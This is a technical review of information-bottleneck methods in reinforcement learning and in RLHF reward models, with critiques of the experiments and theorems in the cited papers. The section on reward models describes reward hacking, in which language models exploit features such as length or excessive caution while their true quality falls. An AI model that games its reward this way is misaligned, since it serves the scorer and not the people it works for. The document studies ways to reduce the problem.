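Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, adapted the variational bottleneck to an agent with two parts: a policy, and a critic that estimates future reward. The agent's actions take the place of Y. They multiplied the prediction term of the usual variational loss by each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic estimated, and left the penalty unchanged. Igl and colleagues expected compression to help most early in training, when the agent has visited only a few places near the start and can easily learn accidental patterns.

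The bottleneck's noise causes bad actions during data collection and makes the critic's estimates erratic. It also destabilizes the weights that the learning algorithm gives to old data, because these weights compare how likely the current and old policies are to choose each action, and each policy has separate noise. Igl and colleagues' selective noise injection replaces Z with its mean when the agent acts and when the critic makes an estimate. It computes a share λ of the policy update without noise and the rest with noise.

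One test used a grid world that generates a new layout of one to three rooms for every episode, so the agent rarely sees the same situation twice. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents without a bottleneck reached it in under 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts.

The main test was CoinRun, a platform game. The agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. Every agent in the main comparison already had weight decay and data augmentation, which covered parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles. Adding dropout or batch normalization made performance on new levels worse, while adding the bottleneck with selective noise improved it. This comparison is a fairly strict control, but each result comes from only three seeds. Without weight decay and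 augmentation, the bottleneck agent learned faster at first but still overfitted, doing worse on new levels as training continued.

Setting λ to 1 removes the noise from training, which reduces the bottleneck to a penalty on large activations. This version did worse than an equal mixture of noisy and noise-free training, so the noise helps in some way that the penalty alone does not. But the agent acts on the mean of Z, with no noise to limit how many bits it carries. The experiment therefore supports training with penalised noise, but it does not show that the acting policy uses less information.

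### Changed physics

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in simulations with physical properties outside the training range. A heavy penalty at the start can stop an agent from learning anything, so they began with a deterministic encoder and raised β gradually. They also built the penalty into the reward, which lets the agent learn to avoid situations that take many bits to handle. (Their formula adds the penalty to the reward where it should subtract it, presumably a misprint.)

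| Task | Training range | Test range | Result with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Force 7–13, pole length 0.45–0.55 | Force 1–40, length 0.1–1.7 | Good in almost all settings, while the ordinary agent failed at unfamiliar lengths |
| HalfCheetah (running) | Body density 750–1,000 | 50–2,000 | Better in most settings, especially at low density |
| Humanoid (running) | Mass and damping 0.8–1.25 times normal | 0.5–1.55 times normal | About 30% more reward on average |

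On CartPole, the compressed agent also scored above 195 out of 200 with a pole 6.8 units long and a force of 160. It had not seen these conditions in training, and the classical bounds do not cover such tests. Both kinds of agent did well on the training settings.

The CartPole result is hard to explain by the removal of irrelevant detail, because the agent observes only four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. An agent trained with noisy perception may instead learn to leave a wider margin for error, which would also help with a longer pole.

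A maze experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the penalty from that of the noisy layer. After training on three mazes, agents continued learning in a fourth. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, they reached a near-optimal score about twice as fast as ordinary agents, while with β = 0.0001 they learned about as fast as ordinary agents. The penalty evidently mattered, but the comparison does not fully isolate it, because an agent with a weak penalty can also shrink its noise. The test measures how fast an agent learns a new maze rather than how well it performs there at first.

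The useful range of β was narrow. On CartPole, the number of unfamiliar settings the agent could handle rose as β increased, then fell sharply. Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen β from results on the test settings, which would inflate the gains. They also claim better generalization than with weight decay or dropout, but report no results for either.

### Paying for bits over a whole episode

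Igl and colleagues and Lu and colleagues penalised each observation separately. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, instead limited the total information an agent takes in over an episode. With rewards r and observations s, the agent maximises

average of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, subject to I(s₁, s₂, … ; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C

where C is the budget and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method turns this into a trainable objective as follows:

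- Replace the unknown distribution of whole sequences of Z with a prior m. As in the variational bottleneck, this gives an upper bound on the information.
- Let the prior predict each representation from the previous one and the action taken, so that m(z₁, z₂, z₃, …) = m(z₁) · m(z₂|z₁,a₁) · m(z₃|z₂,a₂) · …
- Take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum with one cost per step: log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ). The cost is low when the prediction was good.
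- Subtract λ times this cost from the reward at each step. Training raises λ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent has bits to spare.

Suppose the robot with sixteen scenes looks at the same scene ten times in a row and keeps only which side the object is on. A penalty applied to each observation separately counts 1 bit per look, or 10 bits in total. With a good predictor, the first look adds 1 bit and the other nine add none, which matches the true information in the sequence.

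The reward includes a penalty for using bits, so the agent can also save bits by behaving more predictably. In a driving simulation, compressed agents overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car ahead. They used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and keeping more than 30 metres away avoided this increase.

On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method earned a reward of 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, earned 1,978, and versions of the bottlenecks of Igl and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues earned about 530. Part of this lead may come from how the bits are counted. All the counts are upper bounds, and with a fixed prior, information that an earlier observation already supplied is counted again, so the older methods may have used fewer bits than their counts suggest.

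### Robust behaviour and weak guarantees

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested their agents in conditions absent from training. When observations went missing at random, the agent used its predicted representation instead, and it lost less reward than agents that combined an ordinary policy with a separately trained predictor. On a four-legged walker, compressed policies coped better with extra weight and slippery ground than an uncompressed one. Eysenbach and colleagues did not compare these walkers with ones trained with dropout or weight decay. They used larger changes in weight and friction than earlier work had, because the ordinary agents already handled smaller ones.

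Greater caution could explain some of this robustness. A car that keeps its distance has more time to recover from an error, however many bits its encoder uses. Compression may still be the cause, but by changing the agent's behaviour, as the blindfold changed the movements of human demonstrators. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the training task.

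Two of the paper's lemmas give guarantees. Under one of them, an agent that stops observing and relies only on its predictions loses at most R · √(C/2) of its reward, where R is the largest total reward and C is the total information the agent takes from its observations, discounted over time and measured in nats. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a rate of 0.3 bits per observation adds up to about 30 bits. The bound is then 3.2R, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest total reward.

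The other lemma concerns generalization. It treats a random environment as a mixture of fixed ones, each described by a string of b random bits. The chance that a policy's reward in one fixed environment differs from its average reward by more than ε is supposedly at most

(C + 1) / (2bε² − 1)

The lemma cannot be right as stated. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses set up each environment and the first toss alone decides whether the total reward is 0 or 1. A policy that ignores its observations has C = 0, so with ε = 0.4 the formula gives at most a 0.3% chance that the reward is at least ε away from its average. But the reward is always 0.5 away from its average, so the true chance is 100%. The lemma applies a theorem about how much information a trained model stores about its training examples, but C measures how much information a policy reads from its observations while acting. The example of the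 memorising encoder showed why one quantity cannot replace the other.

### Task-driven control

In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) penalised what Z reveals about the true state of the robot and its surroundings, such as the position of a ball, rather than about the camera image. They estimated this information with MINE, the critic-based method that Bai and colleagues later used for cloned policies. The comparison policy had the same architecture but trained only to reduce the cost of the task:

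| Condition | Ordinary policy | Bottleneck policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping short of lava, training conditions (cost) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Same task, very noisy sensor (cost) | 172.4 | 37.4 |
| Catching a ball, training conditions (cost) | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Same task, noisiest images (cost) | 187.5 | 27.1 |
| Same task, average over seven new backgrounds (cost) | 132.9 | 67.9 |
| Grasping a mug, training conditions (failures) | 10.7% | 9.4% |
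| Same task, new rotations (failures) | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Same task, new positions (failures) | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Compression made the policy worse in training conditions on the first two tasks but much better under several kinds of change. The grasping results fit the theory well, because a mug's position matters for picking it up but its rotation hardly does. However, the experiments did not compare compression with dropout or data augmentation. For the ball and the mug, the bottleneck policy also started from the finished ordinary policy and was trained further.

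In the lava task, compression changed the robot's strategy. The robot had to stop 3 metres from a wall, with lava 2 metres beyond that point. The ordinary policy drove straight to the target. The compressed policy first drove into the wall, then moved a fixed distance away from it, so it hardly needed its sensor.

The guarantee comes from an earlier method that required a known model of the robot, in Pacelli and Majumdar's *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (2018). It bounds the average cost when conditions change:

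average cost ≤ Σ over steps of ( risk + I(state;Z) )

Here "risk" is (1/β) times the log of the average of exp(β · cost) in training conditions, which gives extra weight to high costs. The bound applies to any new conditions for which β times the KL divergence from the training conditions is at most I(state;Z).

This condition weakens the case for compression. Removing information lowers the bound, but it also shrinks the range of changes the bound covers. If Z carries no information about the state, the theorem covers no change, even though a policy that ignores its sensor is unaffected by sensor noise. The theorem therefore does not explain the lava result. As printed, it also holds in general only if β is at least 1, and the experiments used values from 1/100 to 1/5. Pacelli and Majumdar also note that the bound needs an overestimate of the information, but MINE gives an underestimate.

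### Bottlenecks in reward models

More recent work applies bottlenecks to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit features that correlate with human approval but don't make a response better, such as length or excessive caution.

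*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a variational bottleneck inside the reward model and leaves the language model uncompressed. Its stated objective penalises only superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), where X is a pair of responses, Z is their representation and Y is the human preference. In practice, the loss pulls every response's representation towards the same Gaussian, so it also penalises useful information.

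Miao and colleagues ran a simulation in which a larger model replaced the human, giving them a true score to compare with the learned reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true score eventually fell while the learned reward kept rising, a clear sign of reward hacking. With the bottleneck, both kept rising, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. The true score also held up better with the bottleneck when the language model trained on prompts from a different source. The usual remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Increasing the penalty helped up to a certain strength and then reduced performance, and it did worse than the bottleneck at every strength tested.

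In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the reward models' accuracy directly, using four language models. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, the bottleneck raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 2.0 percentage points on average. On test data of the same kind as the training data, it raised accuracy in four comparisons and lowered it in four, with an average gain of 0.3 points. The benefit therefore appears mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

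When GPT-4 compared responses, the language models trained with the bottleneck did not always beat those trained on an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty. On two sets of safety prompts, the bottleneck version lost more often than it won for two of the four language models. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set, it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. Miao and colleagues then added a penalty on responses whose representations lie far from those of the original model's responses, because hacked responses tended to be such outliers. With this penalty, the bottleneck version won more often than it lost in these cases too, but the penalty constrains the language model directly, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the bottleneck alone.

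The main comparisons in both papers are with KL penalties, ensembles of reward models and weight averaging. These are strong practical baselines, but comparing against them doesn't show whether dropout or noise inside a single reward model would have done as well.

### Scoring reasoning traces

*I²B-LPO* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the bottleneck to choose which reasoning traces a language model learns from. A trace is the text a model writes while working out an answer. The method starts from several traces for a maths problem, picks a point in each where the model was very uncertain about the next token, and generates alternative continuations from there. It then keeps the traces with the highest bottleneck score and rewards the model for a high score.

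The starting objective minimises I(question;trace) − β · I(trace;answer), but the score they derive is

average over tokens of ( log probability of the token + λ · entropy at that point )

If the model samples tokens from its own distribution, their average log probability is minus the entropy, so this formula's expected score is (λ − 1) times the average entropy. It doesn't measure a compressed layer or the answer. The paper equates this formula with a second one that multiplies each token's entropy by its advantage. The second formula can depend on whether the answer was correct, but the two are not equal in general.

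On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters to 81.5%, compared with 76.2% for the best rival method and 54.4% for standard training. With 14 billion parameters, the lead over the best rival fell to 1.8 points. The test problems were new but of a familiar kind, so these scores don't measure performance under changed conditions. The main comparison also combines the score with the branching method, which alone could raise accuracy by giving the model more varied solutions to learn from.

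*Long Live The Balance* (2026) criticises earlier scores of this kind for failing to measure the balance between exploring new solutions and exploiting known ones. Its own score includes the correct answer:

H(trace|question) + β · I(trace;answer|question)

The derivation begins with a penalty on I(question;trace) but drops the term H(trace), which leaves a bonus for varied traces. If a model chooses among 16 equally likely traces for every question, the bonus is 4 bits whether the traces are the same for all questions, and so carry no information about the question, or completely different for each one. A maths question normally has one correct answer, so the answer adds no information once the question is known, and the second term is strictly zero. In practice, the score can only reflect how much the model's own probabilities change when its prompt includes the answer.
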